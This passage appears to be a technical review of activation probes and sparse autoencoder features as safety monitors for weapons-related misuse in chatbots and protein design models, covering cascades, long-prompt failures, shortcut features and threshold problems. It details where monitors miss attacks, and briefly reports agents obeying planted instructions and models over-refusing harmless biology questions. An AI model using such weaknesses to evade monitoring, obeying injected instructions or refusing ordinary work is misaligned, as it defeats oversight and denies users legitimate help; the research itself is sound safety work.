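The system with a probe used less than a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier did. Anthropic estimates that running it on traffic to Claude Opus 4 adds about 1% to computation. In the month-long trial, the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or about 50 of every 100,000 exchanges. This flag rate includes both correct and mistaken flags, so the number of mistakes cannot be calculated from it.

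Both the paper and Anthropic's public account compare this 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system. The comparison is accurate but overstates the probe's effect, because the team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both systems that used only text classifiers on whole exchanges refused slightly less than the one with a probe. The probe's clearest contribution was reducing the computation the system needed. The system with the probe also withstood attacks better than the other three in tests by people paid to break it.

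The labels behind these results came from Anthropic's rulebook on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not from a control list, so the low flag rate was measured against a boundary that the developer chose. A probe trained to recognise every mention of a listed organism would almost certainly have a much higher flag rate.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on cyberattacks, not biology or chemistry, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The engineering problem they describe would arise with any subject, because current models accept prompts as long as several books.

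They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that combined a harmful request with large amounts of ordinary computer code. Most of these test prompts were longer than 900,000 tokens, and averaging fails badly at this length. If 500 harmful tokens have a z of 4 and the other 899,500 have a z of −2, the average is −1.997, compared with −2 without the harmful request.

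| Probe design | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Sum of highest token scores | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest average over 10 tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe with long training prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token instead of weighting all tokens equally. It still failed on long prompts, because even small weights add up over a million tokens and dilute the signal. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, because a very long harmless prompt is likely to contain at least a few tokens with high scores. The row for this method shows one of the worst versions, and others raised fewer false alarms.

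For further experiments, the team selected a design that takes an attention-weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. They trained it only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 designs and found one that performed about as well as the team's.

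The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, close to the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team simply asked to classify the prompts. This measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and most of the detectors rarely flagged ordinary traffic, so a detector could score this well while missing more than 2% or 3% of attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and it flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security that resembled them.

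Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. Only the prompts in between go to Gemini. This cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. A setting that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini also had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

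### Good rankings can hide poor detection

Many studies summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The measure is convenient because it needs no threshold, but a detector in use does need one, and for a service with millions of users it must be high enough to keep false alarms rare.

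In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, such as those about medical or financial decisions, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including doctors' notes and conversations about mental health. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models, and they needed about a millionth of the computation.

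At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones. The best language model caught 55%, so neither could have worked alone. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes are better suited to the first stage of a cascade. In their cascade, a language model examined the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, and the system averaged the two scores. They also found that a probe improved noticeably with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used. This could help a developer who has few expert-labelled conversations about a particular hazard.

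In biology, a small change in AUROC can accompany a large change in the share of harmful exchanges detected. He and colleagues suspected that earlier probes relied on a few high-scoring words, such as virus names, which both virologists and attackers use. Their probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, which overlap and can all come from one passage. Training penalises the probe for uneven scores on harmless exchanges. On a model from Meta's Llama family, the AUROC for biology rose from 97.40% to 98.21%. At a 1% false-positive rate (1% of harmless exchanges flagged), the probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than earlier probes of this kind.

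The probe has about 262,000 parameters. The team also fine-tuned a language model as a classifier, which added about 90 million parameters. On a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false-positive rates, the probe scored about the same as the classifier on biology (82.15% against 82.40%) and higher on chemistry (76.33% against 66.39%).

These averages combine very different scores on the two biology test sets. The first set mixes attempts to get dangerous information with ordinary chatbot conversations on any subject, so a detector could do fairly well on it by recognising the topic. All the conversations in the second set are about biology, and only some break the rules. On the Llama model, He and colleagues' probe scored 96.00% on the first set and 68.29% on the second. Google's ten-token design, which they retrained for the comparison, fell from 93.41% to 19.58%. The second set is the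 better guide for applying a control list, because most people who discuss a listed organism are likely to be biologists or students.

A threshold can also fail when a detector is used on new cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether probes could predict that an AI agent would obey instructions planted by an attacker, after the agent had read them. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold that Gao had fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. For other probes, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20%. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases and treats the evidence as insufficient, so the result is better read as a caution against relying on AUROC than as an estimate of how often probes fail.

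Part of the problem is that a detector often has several chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance is 5% on each of ten independent attempts at a task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Setting a strict threshold with confidence also takes many examples. Gao shows that it takes at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%. The same formula gives almost 6,000 for a rate of 0.05%, and testing on harmless cases doesn't measure how many harmful ones the detector would catch.

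### What a score means

A probe's score measures how closely an exchange's activations resemble those of the training examples labelled harmful, using whatever features best separated those examples from the rest. A score of 0.73 therefore does not mean that the exchange has a 73% chance of being dangerous, and the features may have little to do with danger.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined what simple probes had learned. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the collections used in training, but 0% to 43% accurate on two new collections of harmful prompts. The team then made harmful prompts innocent while keeping their grammar, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of the innocent versions. Rephrasing these versions removed most of the false alarms, which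 suggests that the probes had been reacting to the form of the request. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar data.

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection and mostly read a single token, so these figures probably make the systems at Anthropic and Google look weaker than they are. Better training examples can remove some shortcuts. For example, the rulebook methods produce harmless examples on the same subjects as the harmful ones, so a probe cannot separate them by topic alone. But more careful studies have found milder forms of the same problem. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the probe classified a message about someone who left by an "emergency exit" while collecting a food delivery as high-stakes, and deleting "emergency" reversed the result.

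He and colleagues ran a test closer to control lists. They took about 64 terms from Anthropic's rulebook, including names of toxins and of the pathogens that American law regulates most strictly, and placed them in 448 plainly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to fix a typo. Every probe and the fine-tuned classifier did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests. Most probes also flagged questions about how to win a video game in which the player spreads a plague.

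Asking the model to judge the text first does not guarantee that a probe detects that judgement. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction to the end of each prompt, telling the model to classify it, and read the activations there. They tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. The instruction raised AUROC by up to about four percentage points, but on two of the three models it helped almost as much when the categories were called "A" and "B" as when they were called "malicious" and "benign". Naming the real categories helped more only at strict thresholds. They do not claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness.

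The source of the labels also limits what a probe's score can mean. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on scores from another classifier, which was trained on examples that a language model wrote to fit the rulebook. Labels taken directly from those examples worked about as well. In the high-stakes study, GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that their probes may simply reproduce how GPT-4o classifies high stakes. They found substantial agreement with human judgements on a sample, which is some reassurance for a concept that most people understand, but fewer people have the expertise to judge whether a conversation would help somebody produce a listed agent.

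The experiments support the claim that a simple calculation on a model's activations can often predict a label. Anthropic's comparison of what a probe detects to Claude's "gut intuitions" suggests something stronger, that the model has formed a judgement about the request and the probe detects it. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text, so they contain no information about the request that an ideal reader of the same text would lack. Activations are useful in practice because the model has already done much of the work of interpreting the text.

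The score on the student's question would therefore not show whether the model knows how to produce botulinum toxin.

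## Do individual features stand for particular hazards?

A probe's single score does not identify a specific entry on a control list. If a language model had a separate direction in its activations for each listed agent, a monitor could check each direction and match every flag to an entry. Features are the closest thing to such directions that researchers have found, and the smallpox feature in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that at least some of them correspond to listed agents.

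### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model can write about far more subjects than there are numbers in one of its activation vectors. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents the extra concepts as directions that are almost at right angles to each other. The slight overlap does little harm because only a few concepts matter for any one word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to recover those few concepts from the activations.

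An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder calculates how active each feature i is, given a token's activations x:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature with a negative sum is inactive. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activity:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and c is a constant. Training adjusts all the weights and directions to make this loss as small as possible:

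loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every activity and lengthening every direction to compensate.

In an invented example, a token from the pharmacy student's question has activations (3, 4). Suppose an SAE has a feature for toxins with direction (1, 0) and one for medicines with direction (0, 1). Activities of 3 and 4 on these features rebuild the activations exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. If the SAE also has a feature for toxins used as medicines, with direction (0.6, 0.8), an activity of 5 on that feature alone rebuilds them exactly with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature,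 even though it adds no information.

For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use. The rarer a concept was in ordinary text, the larger an SAE generally had to be to have a feature for it. This matters for control lists because many of their entries rarely appear in ordinary text.

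### Where the labels come from

The features of a trained SAE are numbered but have no names. To name one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and usually ask a language model to describe what they have in common. To test the description, they can check it against text where the feature is active. Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus rate this match from 0 to 3. Researchers can also raise a feature's activity artificially and see whether the model's output changes as they would expect from the description.

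Automatic labels can be badly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989, but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad et al., 2025) reports two similar cases from a search of Gemma 2 2B for features related to biosecurity. A feature labelled as being about flowers was also active on texts about viral replication, and one labelled as being about financial crises was active on texts about poisoning and terrorism. The SAE may have merged unrelated concepts, or the labels may have described only part of what the features respond to. Either way, someone who matched features to a control list by reading the labels would have missed both Gemma features.

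### Features as detectors of bioweapons prompts

In 2024, Anthropic cautioned against reading too much into the mere existence of features for dangerous subjects. That October, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at the company, tested whether such features were useful for detection. The team trained one classifier on feature activity and another, an ordinary probe, on raw activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

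On Claude 3 Sonnet, features did best on test prompts written by a language model, while raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Features helped most on prompts in other languages or encodings, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for raw activations. In one example, the probe on raw activations classified a student's question about recovering from pneumonia differently depending on whether it was in standard English or text-message spelling, but the feature-based classifier labelled both versions harmless.

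The easiest version to understand was a small decision tree that checked three features. One was active on mentions of contagious or dangerous pathogens, another on aerosols, and the third on keeping a pathogen viable. An inspector could follow such a tree by hand, but decision trees detected harmful prompts less well than classifiers that weighed many features. The three features correspond to a broad class of organism and two activities, not to specific agents, so they are closer to a developer's rulebook than to the Australia Group's list of pathogens.

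Inspecting the features also exposed a flaw in the training data. One feature that counted strongly towards a "harmless" classification was active on instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in the harmless prompts. Further tests showed that the probe on raw activations also relied on these instructions, which would have been hard to see from its weights. Even so, Bricken and colleagues called raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters most.

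### Plain probes usually detect better

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the best method on one set of examples and measured its performance on another, once with SAE-based probes among the candidates and once without. They chose an SAE-based probe for 14 tasks, but average performance was slightly lower when these probes were included.

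The researchers had expected features to be most useful in difficult conditions, such as when examples are scarce, one class is rare or some labels are wrong. They found no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. Features were also less reliable when the test data differed from the training data. For example, one feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but was inactive on the French translation.

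The study also suggests why Anthropic's result was more favourable. Bricken and colleagues had summarised each prompt by each feature's highest activity anywhere in it. They also took the highest value of each number in the raw activations, but a single number there usually has little meaning by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues found that features beat raw activations on 2.2% of datasets when both methods read only the last token. Summarising the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% against a stronger baseline, an attention probe. A forum post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes this pattern, in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

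Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, on a task closer to misuse monitoring. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Their test included disguised harmful requests and innocent requests that quoted harmful text, for example to ask for synonyms of its key words. A plain linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999, even on kinds of prompts it had not seen in training. The best single feature did much worse and could not separate harmful from innocent prompts even in the training data. A combination of about 20 features could separate the training prompts, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar kinds.

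This is partly because an SAE discards information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. Harmful intent may also be too complicated to express as a few simple concepts, however good the SAE is. After these and other negative results, the team made SAE research a lower priority but didn't abandon the method.

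Harmful intent is a hard test, and most list entries do not describe it. Smith and colleagues observe that the few clear successes with features have largely involved simple concepts, and "ricin" is a simpler concept than "harmful intent". Features might therefore do better on the names in a control list than these results suggest. However, names are also the easiest thing to find with a text search, so a feature that only detected a name would add little.

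Features might still have an advantage for obscure entries, because an SAE needs no labelled examples, though a plain probe may need only a few. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe on one to ten examples of the thing to be detected. Adding hundreds or thousands of ordinary examples raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on a spam task and 0.055 on a test of honesty. Adding one or two examples written by a language model for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or more made the probes worse. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so detecting a rare toxin could require more examples.

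The same trade-off appears outside language models. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in a physics model's direction estimates with an AUROC of 0.925, but no individual feature passed the validation tests for that task.

### One model, many possible sets of features

A list-based monitor also needs stable features, so that a list entry matched to a feature this year still has a matching feature when someone trains a new SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features can't be broken down further. They compared eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

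The researchers' main test was to copy features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the SAE had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the feature mostly duplicated information the SAE already had. They found many features of both kinds, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete and the larger ones partly redescribed the same information.

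Leask and colleagues then trained another SAE on the feature directions themselves, to see whether these had simpler components. A feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Such combined features form for the same reason as in the toxin example, where one combined feature had a lower sparsity penalty than two simple ones. They conclude that the right number of features is a subjective choice and recommend trying several SAE sizes for each task.

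Whether a control-list entry such as botulinum toxin has its own feature could depend on the size of the SAE. A small SAE might have one feature for all toxins. A larger one might have a feature for food poisoning and another for cosmetic injections, both of which respond to the toxin's name. Two companies could then match the same entry to different features, and a regulator would have no obvious way to choose between the two matches.

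Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added to these doubts in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and tested whether SAEs could recover them. All four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, mostly common ones in each case. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and an SAE would be likely to miss a rarely mentioned toxin. Bricken and colleagues gave their SAE extra biology text, which improved detection on most of their test sets and may partly solve this problem, but they did not check whether each listed agent had a feature.

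Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' components at or near random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well automatic labels described the features and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features. In one version, training could still turn each feature's direction by up to about 37 degrees, so those SAEs were not entirely random. The results still suggest that a high interpretability score should not reassure a regulator much. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports two further problems: some features are redundant, and some respond to several concepts without this being apparent.

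### Subject matter or danger?

Groups of features can separate virology from the rest of biology fairly cleanly. Ashuach and colleagues identified features that were more active on abstracts about expert-level virology than on general biology, then trained two models to suppress them. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge fell from 68% to 31%, where guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy on ordinary biology questions fell only from 77% to 74%. But the virology abstracts came from PubMed, a public database of medical research, so the features distinguished a specialist subject rather than misuse of it.

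An earlier study, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), used the same test. One of the features it examined was active on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Suppressing this feature changed the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, so it was relevant to the test, but it would also be active on most of a school course in evolution.

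DeLeeuw addressed the question of subject and danger directly in *BioRefusalAudit*, examining whether a model's refusal reflects its internal state or appears only in its wording. DeLeeuw wrote 75 prompts in three grades: 23 on harmless biology, 30 on dual-use biology and 22 that were "hazard-adjacent". All were mild enough for a university lecture, so it was not clear that a model should refuse even the hazard-adjacent ones.

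Five small open models differed widely in what they refused. Gemma 2 2B refused nothing and gave evasive answers to every hazard-adjacent prompt. Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3-mini refused 83% and 87% of harmless prompts. Llama 3.2 1B distinguished most clearly between the two kinds of prompt, refusing 30% of harmless prompts and 91% of hazard-adjacent ones. Gemma 4's refusals depended heavily on prompt format.

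To compare words with activations, DeLeeuw defined a divergence score:

D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

The five numbers in s record how far automated judges considered the answer a refusal, full compliance, partial compliance, a hedge or an evasion. The five in f give the activity of groups of features associated with biology, hazards, refusal, hedging and deception. The matrix T converts s into the pattern of feature activity expected with that answer. D is 0 if the expected pattern and f point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions, so a refusal with active hazard features should have a high D.

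On Gemma 2, the average D was 0.467 for harmless prompts and 0.669 for hazard-adjacent ones. However, DeLeeuw had fitted T to the same 75 prompts, and the order reversed after a calibration on prompts with different framing. On Gemma 4, answers averaged 0.896 and refusals 0.249, with no overlap. But the formula includes the label, so two answers with identical internal activity would get different scores if the judges labelled them differently.

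The result about refusal features comes from a follow-up on Gemma 2, with 100 more explicit prompts in each grade. The table combines the behaviour DeLeeuw reports with the counts of active features.

| Prompts | Answered | Answered, refusal features active | Refused | Refused, hazard features active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 84 | 82 | 16 | 5 |
| Dual-use | 76 | 76 | 24 | 19 |
| Hazard-adjacent | 33 | 33 | 67 | 39 |

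Taken at face value, the counts show refusal features active on 191 of the 193 prompts that the model answered, so their activity did not separate harmless prompts from hazardous ones in that group. The hazard features were little better. They were active on 79% of refused dual-use prompts and 58% of refused hazard-adjacent ones. DeLeeuw adds that someone would have to check the run records to confirm that the flags for dual-use prompts fell only on answers. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* gives separate evidence that such features are not specific to danger. Amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to misuse but also worsened its performance on safe inputs.

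DeLeeuw also tested whether refusals follow legal status more closely than biological danger. Psilocybin, the active compound in some hallucinogenic mushrooms, is in Schedule I of American drug law (unrelated to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention). It has low toxicity, and American regulators have given it a special status to speed its development as a treatment for depression. Gemma 2 refused 25% to 50% of questions about growing it but none of the original hazard-adjacent prompts. Qwen refused at least half of the psilocybin questions. Llama answered all of them but refused most hazard-adjacent prompts.

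Legal status cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 answered every question about growing cannabis, which was in the same federal schedule. DeLeeuw suggests that state laws, commercial acceptance and cultural taboo also matter. The evidence is limited because each figure comes from three or four questions, although a repeat with 27 questions gave results in the same direction. The contrast with hazardous biology is even weaker, because Gemma 2 refused 67 of the 100 hazard-adjacent prompts once they were more explicit.

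These findings come from a weekend project whose internal measurements cover only the Gemma family, so they need replication before anyone relies on them. DeLeeuw's procedure chose the features that best separated high-risk from low-risk prompts, which may explain why so many of them responded to general vocabulary. The project therefore doesn't rule out that models have features for biological danger, but it shows that a plausible set of "hazard" and "refusal" features can easily fail to isolate that danger.

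### What could a company tell a regulator?

The best argument for using features is that people can examine them. If a regulator asks why a company halted an answer, a company using a linear probe can show only a weighted sum of thousands of numbers. With a classifier like Anthropic's small decision tree, it could show which features were active and which passages usually activate them. If a vaccine researcher appealed, a reviewer could see whether the flag depended on a dangerous activity or on a virus's name.

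Such an explanation is only as good as the labels, and the flower and Italian examples show how misleading labels can be. Requiring one also means missing more cases. On Google's test, a company that insisted on a single readable feature would have given up a nearly perfect probe.

Researchers have used features to improve probes. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful and harmless examples very well, and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training the linear probe that later outperformed the features. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE by looking at the texts on which a plain probe scored highest, though they accept that an SAE can separate several causes that a probe combines into one score.

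*Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, which fits their use in checking data. Control-list entries are already known, so a developer can write examples of them and train a probe directly. Explanation may be more valuable in biological design tools. According to *VFUSE* (2026), existing screens there can flag a protein sequence but cannot show which structural features triggered the flag.

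## Can hazards be read inside models that design proteins and genomes?

Models that design proteins and genomes take molecules as input and produce molecules as output, so the pharmacy student could not ask one of them about botulinum toxin. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string from an alphabet of four. A protein language model typically learns by filling in hidden letters, and a genome model by predicting the next one. A protein diffusion model works with three-dimensional structures instead. It starts from disordered atoms and removes the disorder step by step until it reaches a plausible protein. All these models compute activations, so researchers can train probes and SAEs on those activations as they would on a chatbot's.

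A detector in a design model has to recognise from a sequence or a shape what a molecule would do in the body, whereas one in a chatbot can pick up what people say about a toxin. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that biological models have no notion of intent and cannot refuse a request, so methods for making chatbots safe transfer poorly to them. But design models are also the setting closest to the entries on a control list. The Australia Group controls toxins, whether natural, modified or made from scratch, and DNA that codes for a listed toxin or part of one. An altered version of ricin would therefore still be on the list, at least while it was recognisably ricin, but a check that only compares the letters of a sequence might miss it.

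*BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which five chatbots judged 200 sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins. None came close to a classifier built on ESM-2, a protein language model. On the full test set of 844 sequences, that classifier caught 72% of the toxins (margin of error 43% to 89%) while flagging about 1% of the harmless sequences. Comparison with known sequences caught 21% of the toxins. The chatbots failed in different ways. DeepSeek's model, for example, caught 78% of the toxins among the 135 sequences with a recorded response, but it also flagged 18% of the harmless ones.

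### What features in a protein model describe

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on the smallest version of ESM-2, with more than 10,000 features for each of its six layers. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept well, and these matches covered up to 143 concepts. Individual values in the raw activations produced at most 46 matches per layer, covering at most 15 concepts. Features from a model with scrambled weights matched none of the biological concepts, so the matches depend on something the model has learned.

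The matched concepts were mostly binding sites, structural motifs and domains (parts of a protein that fold or function as a unit). Some features were very specific, such as one that responded almost exclusively to the barrel-shaped part of a particular class of receptor. Two similar features responded to barrels of many kinds. These concepts describe shape and chemistry, which a toxin can share with harmless proteins. Swiss-Prot concepts described fewer than 20% of the features. Some of the others may track whether a protein is dangerous, but finding them requires examples of dangerous proteins.

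### A test on hazardous proteins

In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson ran such a test on RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts how a given protein folds. They made 275 pairs, each matching a hazardous protein from an existing test collection with a harmless one of similar length. They recorded activations at three of RFdiffusion3's 18 layers while it partly redesigned each structure. They then trained linear probes to separate hazardous from harmless proteins, some on the raw activations and others on SAE features.

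The scores depended on how the researchers divided the proteins between training and testing. Proteins with a common ancestor tend to have similar sequences, structures and functions. Suppose that 60 of 100 hazardous proteins were closely related snake toxins. A random split would put some of them in each set, so a probe that had learned to recognise only this family would detect about 60% of the hazards in the test set. If all 60 were in the test set, the probe could detect them only by recognising something they shared with other hazards. Yu and Olson therefore grouped the proteins using a threshold of 30% sequence identity and kept each group entirely in the training set or the test set.

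The table gives the average AUROC over five rounds of testing.

| Model and layer | Probe trained on | Random split | Relatives kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design model, layer 6 | Raw activations | 0.722 | 0.592 |
| Design model, layer 6 | SAE features | 0.717 | 0.599 |
| Design model, layer 12 | Raw activations | 0.863 | 0.763 |
| Design model, layer 12 | SAE features | 0.877 | 0.817 |
| Folding model, layer 16 | Raw activations | 0.776 | 0.776 |
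| Folding model, layer 16 | SAE features | 0.774 | 0.758 |

Splitting the data so that no protein family appeared in both the training and test sets lowered every score for the design model. The layer 6 probes then did little better than guessing, which suggests that they had mostly memorised families. This is a general risk with protein models, because *Interpreting features in protein language models using sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that many SAE features are strongly active only on specific families.

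Recognising a family would be somewhat useful for a control list, because an entry such as "conotoxins" covers a whole group of related toxins. But software that compares sequences can already find close relatives. A detector inside the model would add most by finding hazards that don't resemble known ones, and a random split of the data doesn't test for that.

At layer 12 of the design model, the probe using features scored 0.054 higher than the one using raw activations when relatives were kept apart, the opposite of the usual finding in language models. The evidence for this advantage is thin, because each round tested only 54 to 59 cases and the feature-based probe's scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.98. Features gave little or no advantage at the design model's other layers and did slightly worse than raw activations in the folding model. On a larger collection of 1,200 toxins, which the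 researchers could use only with the folding model, features did a little better.

Some individual features also separated the two groups well. The best had an AUROC of 0.819 (the abstract gives 0.84), and about 340 of the 12,288 features at layer 12 were statistically significantly associated with hazard. However, Yu and Olson appear to have scored each feature on the whole collection without separating related sequences, and choosing the best of thousands of features tends to exaggerate its performance. The 0.819 is therefore not comparable with the probe's 0.817.

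One advantage of features is that they show where in a protein the signal comes from. In a viper neurotoxin, the top feature's three most active positions were all in one helix. A reviewer could examine that part of the structure, although the study doesn't establish that the helix makes the toxin dangerous.

The researchers also tried to influence the design model by adding a "hazard" direction to its activations, calculated as the difference between the average hazardous protein and the average harmless one. A separate classifier gave the resulting designs the same score however strongly the researchers applied this direction. They suggest that the redesign may have had too few steps for the change to take effect, or that a later stage, which extracts the sequence, may have outweighed it.

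Steering has also worked poorly in other studies. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* reports that a feature can correlate closely with a concept without controlling what the model generates. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026), steering activations made the sequences less plausible. A reliable correlation is enough for monitoring, but these results give developers little reason to expect that suppressing a hazard feature would make the designs safe.

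### Hazardous or just viral?

*VFUSE* excluded everything tagged as viral from its harmless proteins, along with toxins and virulence factors. Its hazardous set included at least one viral protein, from monkeypox, so a probe could have gained some of its accuracy by recognising viruses rather than hazards.

Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* that viral proteins are easy to recognise in these models. They trained linear probes to tell apart about 5,200 proteins from human viruses and a similar number from cellular organisms. Like Yu and Olson, they kept related proteins together when splitting the data for training and testing. In the larger models, the probes' AUROC was between 0.97 and 1. At a threshold that flagged 1% of cellular proteins, the best probe caught 96.7% of viral ones. Such a probe would still be a poor guide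 to what is controlled, because the viruses it was trained to detect included papillomaviruses, some of which cause warts and none of which are on the Australia Group's list.

Probes detect viral proteins partly because these proteins are less familiar to the models. Cellular proteins outnumber viral ones by about 119 to 1 in the training data that Bigot and colleagues examined, and the models are worse at predicting missing amino acids in viral proteins. But in the model with the best probe, a classifier that used only this difficulty caught only 39.2% of viral proteins at the same threshold, so the activations must contain more specific information. Viral proteins were separable even in ESM3-open, whose developers excluded viral sequences from its training data.

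### What remains after dangerous data is left out

Leaving dangerous data out of training is one of the main safeguards for biological models that anyone can download. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests, BioRiskEval, to check how well this had worked. In these tests, Evo 2's hidden layers still contained signals related to the effects of mutations in human viruses and to the virulence of influenza. The mutation signals were about as informative as the predictions of a protein model trained without such filtering.

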